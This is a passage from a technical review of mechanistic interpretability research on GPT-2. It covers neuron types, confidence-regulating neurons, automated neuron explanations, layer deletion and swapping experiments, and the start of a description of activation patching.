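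Newer tools describe a state in ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe a state in words and another to rebuild the state from that description. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and only indirectly rewards true descriptions, but the descriptions became more informative during training. GPT-2 would be a poor subject because both copies start from the model under study, and GPT-2 writes too badly to produce useful descriptions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a simpler tool that uses one linear map per layer to list the concepts in a state. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, argues that improving, evaluating and deploying methods that inspect activations directly is more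 urgent now that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

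## What do the neurons do at different depths?

In the early blocks, many of the neurons that researchers can interpret respond to a particular word or position. From about halfway through the network, more and more neurons directly raise the scores of particular next tokens. Near the end, many neurons lower these scores or adjust how confident the prediction is. These descriptions fit only a small share of GPT-2's neurons, and most of the others have no simple description.

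A single neuron adds this vector to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x + b)\; w_{\text{out}}$$

Here $x$ is the normalised vector that enters the MLP, $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ are the neuron's input and output directions, and $b$ is its bias.

To study what a neuron responds to, researchers can run text through the model and look for what the tokens with the highest activations have in common. They can also study its direct effect on the model's predictions by multiplying its output direction by the unembedding, $w_{\text{out}}W_U$, which gives one number for each of the 50,257 vocabulary tokens. Ignoring later blocks and the final LayerNorm, each number is how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit per unit of activation.

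Mor Geva and colleagues helped establish both approaches. In 2021 they compared the MLP to a memory in which a neuron's input direction is a key that matches certain texts and its output direction is the value stored under that key. In 2022 they argued that MLPs build predictions by promoting groups of related tokens.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

If separately trained models all develop a neuron for the same thing, that neuron is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) searched for these "universal" neurons in five models with the same size and design as GPT-2 Medium. Researchers at Stanford had trained the five models on the same data from different random starting weights, so the results describe models closely related to OpenAI's GPT-2 Medium, not that model itself.

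Gurnee's team ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated each neuron of the first model with every neuron of the other four. Among 98,304 candidates per model, some will correlate well by chance. They therefore subtracted a baseline, the best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer:

$$\varrho = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{j}^{m}\right)$$

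Here $\rho_j^m$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_j^m$ is the correlation with a random mixture. If a neuron's correlation averages 0.8 with its best matches and 0.25 with the mixtures, its excess correlation is 0.55.

Only 1,253 neurons, or about 1.3%, exceeded the chosen threshold of 0.5, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer as models grow, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M is about as small as GPT-2 Small and had only 1.3%.

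A neuron's best match in the other model was usually at a similar depth, so neurons seem to specialise by depth. The input to GELU for universal neurons was usually negative, with rare large positive values, as we would expect of neurons that each respond to one specific thing. For most other neurons, the input followed a bell curve.

Gurnee and colleagues sorted many of the universal neurons into families. The table counts the 24 blocks from 1.

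| Family | What activates the neuron | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token | One word or part of a word | Blocks 1 and 2 |
| Position | Certain positions in the text | Blocks 1 to 3 |
| Previous-token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma | Blocks 5 to 7 |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | No particular depth |
| Topic or context | Places in Canada, medical abstracts, text that isn't English | No depth reported |

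Some single-token neurons are for individual letters, and respond most to the letter itself and less to tokens that begin with it. Eighteen of the 26 English letters had at least one such neuron. Single-token neurons in early layers are surprising because the embedding matrix already has a separate row for each token. But a common word can have four tokens, depending on capitalisation and whether a space comes first. Neurons can group or separate these variants, which the embeddings alone may not do well enough.

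*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) tracks five models of GPT-2 Small's size during training. The share of universal neurons rose from 4.7% a quarter of the way through training to 5.7% at three quarters. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. This share was above 90% in the last two blocks and lowest in the early-middle blocks.

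When Nandan and colleagues set universal neurons to zero one block at a time, block 1 had by far the largest effect on the predictions. Every later block depends on what block 1 writes, including the mark that produces the attention sink, so the large effect doesn't show that its neurons contribute more to the prediction directly. They also report that zeroing all the non-universal neurons hardly changed the output. That would mean GPT-2 barely needs 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe, so the control group may have been a much smaller sample.

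### Raising and lowering next-token scores

Neurons in later blocks are often easier to understand by their output. Gurnee and colleagues found some that raise the logits of a coherent set of tokens, such as the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. They call these prediction neurons. Suppression neurons lower the logits of such a set, for example tokens that contain an opening bracket. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary, for instance by raising the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowering the rest.

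Two statistics of the 50,257 logit effects can detect the first two kinds automatically. Skew is positive if the extreme values lie mostly above the mean and negative if they lie mostly below it. Kurtosis is high if a few values lie far from the rest. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, they would work like this:

| Effect on the logits | Skew | Kurtosis | Kind of neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises 2 tokens by 1, leaves 98 unchanged | 6.9 | 48 | Prediction |
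| Lowers 2 tokens by 1, leaves 98 unchanged | −6.9 | 48 | Suppression |
| Raises 50 tokens by 1, lowers 50 by 1 | 0 | 1 | Partition |
| Follows a bell curve | 0 | 3 | None of these |

Partition neurons stand out by the high variance of their effects.

In all five Medium-sized models, prediction neurons became steadily more common from about the middle of the network, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them at the very end. Five Pythia models showed largely the same pattern despite having separate embedding and unembedding matrices, which suggests that GPT-2's shared matrix does not explain it.

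Some neurons lower scores that the model has just raised, which seems odd. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that neurons that suppress year tokens are active far more often when the next token is a year. They propose that several neurons each estimate how likely a year is, with partly independent errors, and that their sum is more accurate than any one of them. This explanation fits the data, but they did not test it by removing some of the neurons.

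The first half has few prediction neurons, but its neurons can still affect the prediction through later blocks. The test misses these indirect effects, much as the logit lens does, because it measures only the direct path to the logits. For example, when one neuron in block 5 is active, it makes an attention head in block 6 attend more to the first position. In the median head, the vector that attention copies from that position is 19 times shorter than the one it copies from an average token, so the neuron partly switches the head off.

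### Neurons that adjust confidence

One neuron in block 24, the last block of Gurnee and colleagues' main model, had the 15th-largest weights of all 98,304 neurons, but its effects on the logits varied less than any other neuron's. Large weights with almost no direct effect seem wasteful, because training penalises large weights and a neuron in the last block can influence only the output.

Entropy neurons make the prediction more or less spread out but barely change the order of the candidates. They act through the final LayerNorm. Suppose the last state has a length of 100 and gives two candidate tokens logits of 5 and 0. An entropy neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 75, in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The state is now 125 long, so LayerNorm divides it by a number 25% larger, and the logits become 4 and 0. The loss rises from 0.007 to 0.018 if the first token is correct,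 and falls from 5.0 to 4.0 if the second is.

In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism in GPT-2 Small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then did the same while holding LayerNorm's divisor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons in the last block, the two results were about the same. For entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed about 80% of the effect. The figure was similar in Llama 2 7B, but only 30–40% in Pythia and Gemma. Consistent with this, Baroni and colleagues found that removing such neurons from a version of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm had no effect.

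About a dozen of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits when passed through the unembedding, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into these dimensions. Stolfo and colleagues suspect that dropout, the random zeroing of values during training, helps create them. Of two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in dropout, the one trained with it had more of these dimensions.

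When a sequence of 100 tokens repeats, GPT-2 Small predicts the second copy with great confidence. Stolfo and colleagues kept neuron 2378, an entropy neuron in the last block, from rising above its average activation in the first copy, and the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. With naturally repeated phrases, it fell by up to 20%. The neuron therefore lowers the model's confidence, which limits the loss if the repetition ends.

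### An on-off pattern in GPT-2 Small

In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), Peter Balogh used the neurons of OpenAI's original GPT-2 Small to argue that each late MLP makes a nearly binary decision about whether a token needs complicated processing. He fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output on Wikipedia text. He measured how much complicated processing a token received by the length of the nonlinear part of the output, which the map left unexplained. He then looked for neurons that were active (activation above 0.1) on a very different share of the most nonlinear tokens than of the most linear ones.

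Counting from 1, the pattern changed with depth:

- **Blocks 2 to 4** each had one "gateway" neuron, which was active in nearly all the activation patterns that marked slightly nonlinear tokens.
- **Blocks 5 to 7** had no neurons that stood out in this way.
- **Blocks 8 to 12** each had a neuron that was active mainly on nonlinear tokens. In most of these blocks, it was opposed to one or more neurons that were usually active.

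Block 1 didn't fit the sequence and looked more like the later blocks.

The clearest case was block 12. Seven neurons there were active on 75–99% of the most linear tokens but only 16–26% of the most nonlinear ones. Neuron 2123 was active on 0.4% of the most linear tokens and 80.7% of the most nonlinear ones. The next table groups 500,000 tokens by how many of the seven neurons were active. The last column shows how much perplexity rose when Balogh removed block 12's whole MLP for those tokens.

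| Of the seven, active | Share of tokens | Neuron 2123 active | Length of MLP output | Perplexity without the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194 | +43.3% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126 | +31.6% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 89 | +19.1% |
| 6 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76 | +14.7% |
| 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70 | +10.1% |

So the eight neurons are a good indicator of how much the MLP matters for a token, but they don't control it. Setting neuron 2123 to zero changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, while the 43.3% increase came from removing all 3,072 neurons.

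Some of the evidence for a binary switch is weaker than it looks. Balogh reports that neuron 2123 is 93–98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven, meaning that only 2–7% of the tokens that activate at least one of the pair activate both. But neuron 2123 is active on 11.3% of tokens and one of the seven on 78.3%. Two unrelated neurons with these rates would be 89% exclusive, compared with the 95.7% he measured for this pair. He also used eight neurons from the block to predict which tokens were among the 25% most nonlinear. Predictions from on-off values were right 79.2% of the time and those from exact activations 78.8%, so rounding to on or off lost no accuracy. However, always answering "no" would be right 75% of the time, so the exact activations added only 3.8 percentage points that rounding could have lost.

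The controls are more convincing. Across 1,000 random sets of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active one, the rare neuron's activity varied by at most 53.5 percentage points with the number of others active, compared with 94.3 points in the real set. An untrained GPT-2 showed no such pattern, so training must have created it. But Balogh chose the real neurons because they differed most between linear and nonlinear tokens, while the neurons in the other sets were picked at random. A fairer control would apply the same selection to data with no such pattern.

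The pattern was much weaker in GPT-2 Medium and Large, but Balogh tested neurons there with the same numbers as the ones in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 of GPT-2 Medium is no more likely to correspond to neuron 2123 of GPT-2 Small than any other neuron is, so the result is weak evidence about larger models.

### Is the full pattern only in the last block?

A follow-up paper, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), describes the seven usually active neurons in block 12 and 20 others that belong to the opposing group around neuron 2123. Five of the 20 form a core that almost always activates together. For the closest pair, 99.8% of the tokens that activated at least one neuron activated both. The highest such overlap in any other block was 38%, so Balogh concludes that the full structure exists only in the last block. He predicts that deeper models also have it in their last block, but has not tested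 this.

The comparison between blocks isn't fair, though, because the neurons in the other blocks came from an automatic search. In block 12, the same search found a highest overlap of only 12%, so it missed the structure the earlier analysis had found there. It could also have missed similar groups in other blocks.

The two papers also report different activation rates for neuron 2123. In the first, its activation is above 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and above 1.0 on 6.2%. In the second, the figures are 70.9% and 11.3%. Part of the gap may arise because the second paper ignores the activation's sign at the lower threshold, and GELU gives small negative values for many inputs.

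Balogh interprets the 20 core neurons as resetting the prediction towards common words such as "the" and "and", but at least some of them seem more likely to be entropy neurons, which have long output vectors with little direct effect on the logits. Four of the 20 (2123, 2910, 584 and 2378) have the same numbers as entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues had identified in the last block of GPT-2 Small, a match that neither of Balogh's papers mentions. This would explain why removing the core raises perplexity by only 0.2%, even though the core supplies 54% of the output's length on the tokens that strongly activate neuron 2123. It could also explain why neuron 2123 stood out, because a rarely active neuron with a long output vector makes the nonlinear part long whenever it is active.

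Hedging might also explain two results that seem to conflict. Balogh found that when at least five of the seven neurons are active, block 12's MLP lowers the average probability of the correct token by up to 0.02. He suggests skipping the MLP when all seven are active, to save computation and improve the predictions. But in the first paper, removing the MLP for those tokens raised perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true because perplexity is especially sensitive to very low probabilities. For example, if the MLP changes the correct token's probability from 0.9 to 0.8 in one place and from 0.01 to 0.05 in another, the average falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 5.

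### What keeps most neurons off?

A neuron needs some kind of threshold if it is to stay off for most tokens. Its bias could provide one, but Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, found that the bias does little of this work. The normalised vectors that enter an MLP have a mean $\bar{x}$ that is far from zero. Averaged over tokens, a neuron's input to GELU is exactly

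$$w_{\text{in}}\cdot \bar{x} + b$$

If $w_{\text{in}}\cdot\bar{x}$ is −1.2 and the bias is −0.1, the neuron's pre-activation for an average input is −1.3. A token activates the neuron only if the token's difference from the average adds more than 1.3.

In four middle layers of GPT-2 Medium, the median neuron's resting value was between −1.52 and −0.99. The first term was typically 15 to 18 times as large as the bias, and exceeded it in over 99% of neurons. In an untrained copy, neurons rested near zero and were active about half the time. Training therefore gives most neurons an input direction that points slightly away from the average vector. Fixed parameters, such as biases in earlier blocks, supply 10–32% of that average in GPT-2 Medium, so it doesn't come only from the text.

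These measurements describe GPT-2 Medium's weights and average activity. The experiments that changed the average direction used other models. In one layer of Microsoft's Phi-2, Tuomi removed the part of each state that lay along the average direction, and the share of neurons with activations above 0.5 rose about ninefold. Removing an equally large part along a random direction had almost no effect. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-1.5B responded the same way. GPT-2 probably would too, because its weights have the same structure. Two OPT models are exceptions because LayerNorm's bias cancels the average direction's influence.

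Tuomi also warns against reading much into GPT-2 Medium's rank correlation of at least 0.91 between a neuron's resting value and the share of tokens that activate it. A neuron whose average input is lower will almost inevitably be positive less often. In Phi-2, shuffling the resting values among neurons and recomputing their activity still gave correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. Data from four layers also don't explain why the share of active neurons rises with depth in GPT-2 XL.

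### Automatic explanations

Inspecting neurons by hand is too slow for a whole model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain each of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. They gave GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activations, and it summarised what seemed to activate the neuron. A model then used only this explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text, and the explanation's score measured how well the predictions matched the real activations. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 means the explanation was no help.

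Explanations of most neurons scored poorly. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* gives an average score of 0.147 for layer 10. Scores might well be higher in early layers, where neurons that respond to a single word should be the easiest to summarise, but one layer's average can't confirm this. Scores can also be low because the model writing the explanations is weak. According to OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, more capable models wrote better explanations, but GPT-4's were still worse than those written by people.

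Even good scores may overstate how well an explanation describes a neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) checked whether GPT-2 XL's neurons were active on all the texts an explanation covered and on no others. The most confident explanations still had high error rates. Changing the neurons' activations also gave little or no evidence that the model used those neurons to represent the explained concept.

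Many neurons are also hard to explain because they respond to several unrelated things. If 60% of a neuron's strong activations are on place names and 40% are on legal terms, an explanation that covers only place names misses two fifths of them, and one that covers both lists two concepts instead of identifying one. Bills and colleagues also searched layer 10 for weighted combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. According to Bau Lab, these reached an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of single neurons. The search selected for high scores, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 uses those combinations, but it suggests that single neurons are often the wrong unit to explain. Researchers have therefore moved on to explaining the features of sparse autoencoders, as *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) does for several models.

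## What happens when a layer is removed, swapped or repeated?

Deleting one of GPT-2's middle blocks leaves most of the model's top predictions unchanged, and swapping two neighbouring blocks does even less damage. Deleting the first block ruins the predictions. Lad and colleagues used this contrast and several layer-by-layer statistics to argue that language models work in four stages. The stages fit the averages reasonably well, but the middle blocks could also be robust because many blocks make small, partly interchangeable corrections.

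### Deleting and swapping

Lad and colleagues swapped and deleted blocks in all four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models. To swap blocks 3 and 4, they ran the blocks in the order 1-2-4-3-5. To delete block 3, they ran 1-2-4-5, so block 4 received block 2's output. They made one change at a time, ran a million tokens from The Pile through the model without retraining it, and compared its predictions with those of the original model.

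The models generally kept 72–95% of their original top predictions when a block was changed. The exception in every model was block 1, where changes made the predictions extremely uncertain, spread over many tokens, instead of making the model repeat one token. Swapping the last two blocks had a similar effect in some models, but GPT-2 largely kept its predictions.

At the lower end of that range, one change alters more than a quarter of the top predictions, a large effect for a block the model supposedly hardly needs. But a changed top prediction can be harmless. If two candidates have probabilities of 31% and 30%, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order without affecting the loss much. In an earlier deletion test on transformers, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial and that deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity.

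The layer-deletion test repeated a 2016 experiment by Veit and colleagues on image networks. Networks with residual connections still worked after a layer was deleted, even though they hadn't been trained for it, while networks without them did not. The first layer was exceptionally important in the image networks too. So the robustness probably comes largely from adding each layer's output to a running vector, not from anything specific to language.

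The additive form also helps explain why swapping is milder than deleting. If two neighbouring blocks add $f$ and $g$ to the state they read, the normal and swapped results are

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

The normal and swapped orders both include a contribution from each block, and only the blocks' inputs differ. Suppose the state is the number 10, block $f$ adds 10% of its input, and block $g$ always adds 2. The normal order, $f$ then $g$, gives 13. Swapping the blocks gives 13.2, an error of 0.2, while deleting $f$ gives 12, an error of 1.

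### Why is block 1 different?

Lad and colleagues describe the first layer as an extension of the embedding that depends only on the current token. In GPT-2, however, the first layer can also use context, because its attention heads can read every earlier position and its MLP receives a vector that already includes their output. Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel, so its first MLP receives only the current token, but its first attention sublayer can still read earlier ones.

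It is still reasonable to think of block 1 as finishing the embedding, because the first layer changes the state far more than a middle layer does. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that the first and last layers of Pythia-410M turn the states by close to 90°, and most middle layers by roughly 26°. Removing block 1 from GPT-2 leaves the later blocks with bare embeddings, which they never received as input in training. It also removes the mark that block 1 writes at the first position, which the attention sink in GPT-2 Small depends on.

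The collapse therefore does not measure how much block 1 contributes by combining information from different tokens. One could test this by replacing block 1's output for each token with its average output for that token across many texts. The later blocks would then receive states similar to those they normally receive, lacking only the information block 1 had taken from the context.

### The four proposed stages

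| Stage | Approximate depth | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few blocks | Join word pieces and nearby words into units |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the midpoint | Build features that depend on context |
| Prediction ensembling | Midpoint to about 90% | Turn features into candidate next tokens |
| Residual sharpening | Last 10% or so | Suppress poor candidates and settle the probabilities |

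Lad and colleagues based these stages on the experiments above, on the groups of similar layers in the CKA map, and on measurements from up to five model families.

#### Joining word pieces

When GPT-2's tokenizer splits a word, the model must recombine the pieces somewhere, which requires attention to the tokens just before. Lad and colleagues measured how strongly each layer attends to tokens 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 places back. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi, early layers attended much more strongly to nearby tokens, and this bias weakened with depth.

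Part of that decline may come from the attention sink. Attention weights sum to 1, so if the first position starts to take half of a head's attention, the previous token's share can fall from 20% to 10% even if it still gets more weight than any other token after the first. Leaving out the first position and rescaling the remaining weights would separate this effect from a real shift away from the previous token.

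Lad and colleagues found more specific evidence in a head in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B. They compared 16-token inputs whose last four tokens formed one word, such as "refurbishments", with inputs whose last four tokens did not. From the last token of a word, the head attended most strongly to the word's first token, a pattern that did not appear in the other inputs. This shows that a head in one model can help join word pieces, but not that this joining ends after a few layers.

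#### Building features

The evidence for the second stage is that information about meaning increases before a confident prediction appears. Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. For example, "bank" has different meanings in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. The entropy of the logit lens predictions stayed high until about the midpoint.

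In the five models plotted, including GPT-2 XL, probe accuracy ranges from a little over 50% to a little over 60%, and guessing would give 50%. The test also disadvantages models that read from left to right, because their representation of "bank" in "the bank of the river" can't contain anything about "river". The layer where accuracy peaks is therefore more informative than the peak accuracy itself, although standardising the coordinates to curb rogue dimensions could change which layer that is.

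The claim that the first half makes little progress towards the next token depends on the logit lens. Yom Din and colleagues' linear shortcut recovered GPT-2 XL's final top token from early layers in many cases. The second-stage blocks may therefore already contribute to the prediction in a form that GPT-2's output step can't yet decode.

#### Forming the prediction

From around the midpoint, the entropy of the logit lens predictions falls steadily, and so does their KL divergence from the final prediction. Lad and colleagues describe the early KL divergence as low in one sentence, but their plot shows it starting high. Prediction neurons also become common from about the midpoint, as in Gurnee and colleagues' models, and are most numerous at roughly 85% of the depth. The KL divergence falls fastest where these neurons become more numerous.

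This agreement suggests that prediction neurons cause the fall, but doesn't show that they do. The same test classifies nearly 15% of a layer's neurons as prediction neurons in the best Phi models, five to eight times the proportion in GPT-2, which implies only about 2–3% in GPT-2. The other neurons and the attention heads also write to the residual stream, so they could contribute to the fall too.

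"Ensembling" refers to Gurnee and colleagues' idea that several neurons together estimate more accurately than any one of them. To test this in GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues took 32 prediction and suppression neurons that strongly affect the scores of tokens ending in "-ing". They trained probes to predict from the neurons' activations whether the next token would have that ending. The best single neurons, which were suppression neurons, did about as well as the model. A probe that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model.

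The probe was trained on this one yes-or-no question and GPT-2 was not, so the comparison between them is uneven. The gain from combining neurons is more relevant, because it means their errors are at least partly independent. Testing whether GPT-2 combines the neurons in the same way would require changing some of their activations.

#### Sharpening it

Near the end of the network, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. MLP outputs are also longest in the final layers of all 16 models that Lad and colleagues plotted. But the residual stream grows too, so a longer output doesn't necessarily contribute more, and the ratio of the two lengths would be a better measure.

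In the main experiment on this stage, Lad and colleagues repeated layers instead of removing them. They ran each of five consecutive blocks twice, so that a sequence such as 5-6-7 became 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating blocks from the second half of the network consistently lowered the entropy of the final prediction, but repeating earlier blocks did not. They also report better benchmark scores when the repeated layers were at 80–90% of the network's depth, and give results for Qwen 2.5 on HellaSwag as the example.

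The late blocks tend to make predictions more confident, but they could do this either by lowering the scores of bad candidates or by raising the score of the best one. If there are only two candidate tokens, with logits of 2 and 0, either raising the higher logit by 1 or lowering the other by 1 increases the top token's probability from 88% to 95%. The repetition experiment therefore can't show that suppression neurons are the cause.

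Entropy neurons in GPT-2's last block can lower its confidence, so late processing doesn't always make the model more confident. The conference version of the study, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, renames the last stage "residual calibration", which fits these neurons better. Its abstract also calls the account of the stages a hypothesis instead of a framework.

### How distinct are the stages?

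Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the borders between stages are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that tokens may follow different paths. GPT-2 XL's second "plasma" is one such token, because it becomes readable well after prediction ensembling should have begun. An average curve that bends at the midpoint could come from tokens that each change abruptly at a different depth.

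Some measurements show no clear bend. For example, Feng and colleagues found that KL divergence fell steadily in GPT-2 Large. They used sentences designed to test grammar, while Lad and colleagues used varied text, so the type of text may affect where a stage appears to begin.

Swapping two blocks hurts the model at the ends of the network but does little harm throughout the middle, where the border between feature engineering and prediction should lie. If that border were sharp, swapping two blocks across it should hurt more than swapping two within a stage. The results are therefore evidence against a sharp border there, though not against a gradual change in what the blocks do.

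Deletion is also a crude way to measure a block's importance, because it can produce states that never occur in normal use. Suppose a block adds 5 to some coordinate for every token, plus or minus 1 depending on the context. Deleting the block shifts every state by about 5, even though only the variation of plus or minus 1 carries information about the context. Replacing the block's output with its average would remove only that variation. Lad and colleagues chose deletion because it matches the swap experiment more closely. Their results could therefore overstate what some blocks contribute, and could understate it where later blocks make up for the missing one.

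### Many small corrections

On the rival view, the middle blocks share much the same work, so losing one costs little. Liu and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might use its depth:

- In compositional assembly, each layer builds a more abstract level on top of the one before.
- In procedural assembly, the layers are successive steps along a smooth path, and more layers allow smaller steps.
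- In ensemble averaging, many layers estimate the same overall change, each with its own error, and the errors partly cancel.

Liu and colleagues' evidence comes from Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and OPT, not GPT-2. In Pythia-410M, the middle layers turned the states of 99.6% of tokens by small, fairly even amounts. The states of the remaining tokens hardly turned in much of the network, and the tokens inspected from this group were the first in their documents. In models with massive activations, this needn't mean that processing has stopped, because an ordinary update barely turns a very long vector. In deeper models, each layer turned the states less, by an average angle roughly inversely proportional to depth. The researchers take these results as evidence against compositional assembly, in which they would expect simple inputs to stop changing early and extra layers to add new levels of abstraction.

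To distinguish the other two possibilities, they looked at how the loss depends on depth. If each of $\ell$ layers contributes $1/\ell$ of the total change with an independent error, the errors add up to something proportional to $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss caused by limited depth is

$$L_{\text{depth}} \propto \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell}}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{\ell}$$

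Doubling the number of layers should halve this part. If the path is smooth and the layers are well trained, the theory instead predicts that it scales as $1/\ell^3$, so doubling the depth should cut it to an eighth. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from Chinchilla, a set of language models that DeepMind trained at many sizes, and separated the effects of width, depth and amount of training data. The exponent for depth was 1.2, with a standard error of 0.3. It was 1.1 when they didn't count the first and last layers.

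They then trained small networks to imitate a 128-layer network. When the imitated network had unrelated weights in every layer, the exponent was close to 1, as in the language models. When all its layers had the same weights, which creates a smooth path, the exponent reached 3. But even then it stayed near 1 if the target predictions were sharply peaked, because training had not finished. Predictions for real text are often peaked too, so an exponent near 1 supports averaging but doesn't rule out a smooth path.

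Neighbouring updates in the language models also had weakly related directions, which is evidence against a smooth path. Averaging is still possible, even though layers that estimate the same change would be expected to write similar vectors. The small networks that seemed to use averaging also had nearly perpendicular updates, so the shared part of each update can be small compared with its error. But layers that compute completely different things would also write perpendicular updates, so the directions alone can't show whether a block is repeating its neighbour's computation.

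Comparing the four GPT-2 models can't show how loss depends on depth alone, because each larger model is both deeper and wider. The larger models seem to spread similar processing over more blocks, since Yom Din and colleagues' results for the four sizes largely overlapped at the same relative depth.

Lad and colleagues' swap experiment gives more direct evidence for GPT-2 XL, comparing the directions of sublayer outputs with and without a swap. In the feature-engineering stage, when an MLP ran one place early, its output was more like the normal output of the block it had displaced than like its own. This fits the idea that neighbouring MLPs make whatever correction the current state needs, although the effect was weaker than in Pythia 1.4B. In the second half of the model, moved MLPs still produced their usual output, which was nearly perpendicular to their neighbours' outputs. The later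 MLPs therefore seem more specialised and less interchangeable.

In the second half of GPT-2 XL, neighbouring attention sublayers produced similar outputs, which Lad and colleagues interpret as redundancy. But attention heads copy a nearly constant vector from the first position, and this could make the outputs similar even if the parts that depend on the text differ.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that layers in five of seven model families tend to counteract the layer just before, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 between neighbouring layers' updates. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so "correction" in GPT-2 should not be taken to mean that each block undoes the previous block's work. In the models that do show it, a layer adjusts the strength of its correction to the previous layer's output. Swapping neighbouring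 layers should therefore do more harm in those models than in GPT-2, because the correction would come before the update it is meant to correct.

### How far back do blocks need to read?

Joseph Miller tested how much GPT-2's later blocks depend on the outputs of much earlier ones. He changed the model so that each sublayer could read only the outputs of the last $k$ layers instead of the whole residual stream. The layer horizon is the smallest $k$ at which the model still works normally. A short horizon would mean that blocks build mainly on recent outputs, in long chains. This would be hard to reconcile with the view that GPT-2 consists mostly of short, independent paths from input to output.

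GPT-2 Small seemed too shallow to have such a horizon. In GPT-2 XL, the loss fell smoothly as the horizon lengthened, from nearly 9 at the shortest to its normal value of about 3.14, with no clear cut-off. It fell fastest between horizons of 10 and 25 layers, so many blocks seem to depend on information from well before their immediate neighbours.

The result for the 25-layer horizon is less informative because that limit doesn't affect roughly the first half of GPT-2 XL's 48 blocks, so some of the improvement with longer horizons comes from leaving more blocks unchanged. Limiting only the blocks after the 20th would avoid this for horizons up to 20. A short horizon may also remove the massive activation at the first position, which the model produces early and carries forward. The higher loss could then come partly from a broken attention sink rather than from missing information about the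 text.

### Groups of similar blocks

The two views are compatible if blocks form groups that do different work, with averaging within each group, as Liu and colleagues themselves suggest. They gave Pythia-12B the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and corrupted the embeddings of the landmark's name, so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". Then they restored one state at a time from the original run. Restoring a state in either of two separate groups of layers helped recover the answer. The earlier group seemed to combine the tokens of the name, and the later one to retrieve the city. Within each group, the size of the effect fluctuated from layer to layer, as one might expect if several layers share the work.

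Csordás and colleagues also found a late group of layers in newer models. At about the depth where layers start to matter less for later tokens, the logit lens prediction starts to match the model's final prediction much more often. These late layers therefore seem mainly to refine the prediction for the current token.

Swapping neighbouring blocks is a weak test of whether GPT-2's blocks are grouped into stages, because two neighbours will usually belong to the same stage. Moving a block by different distances would be a better test. If the middle blocks are interchangeable, moving block 10 of GPT-2 XL to position 35 should do little more damage than moving it to position 15. If they form stages, the damage should rise once the block leaves its own stage.

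## Can layer-wise statistics show which computation took place?

Layer-wise statistics alone can't show which computation GPT-2 carried out. Researchers have traced a few of its computations by changing activations and watching the output, and these cases can be used to test what the statistics reveal. In the best-understood case, curves of norm or CKA would reveal almost nothing about how GPT-2 finds the answer, and the logit lens would reveal little more than the last step. Interventions can also miss what a component does, because later parts of the model can compensate when researchers remove it.

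### Activation patching

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another to see whether it changes the answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as "The Colosseum is in".
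3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation, such as the output of one attention head, with the saved one.

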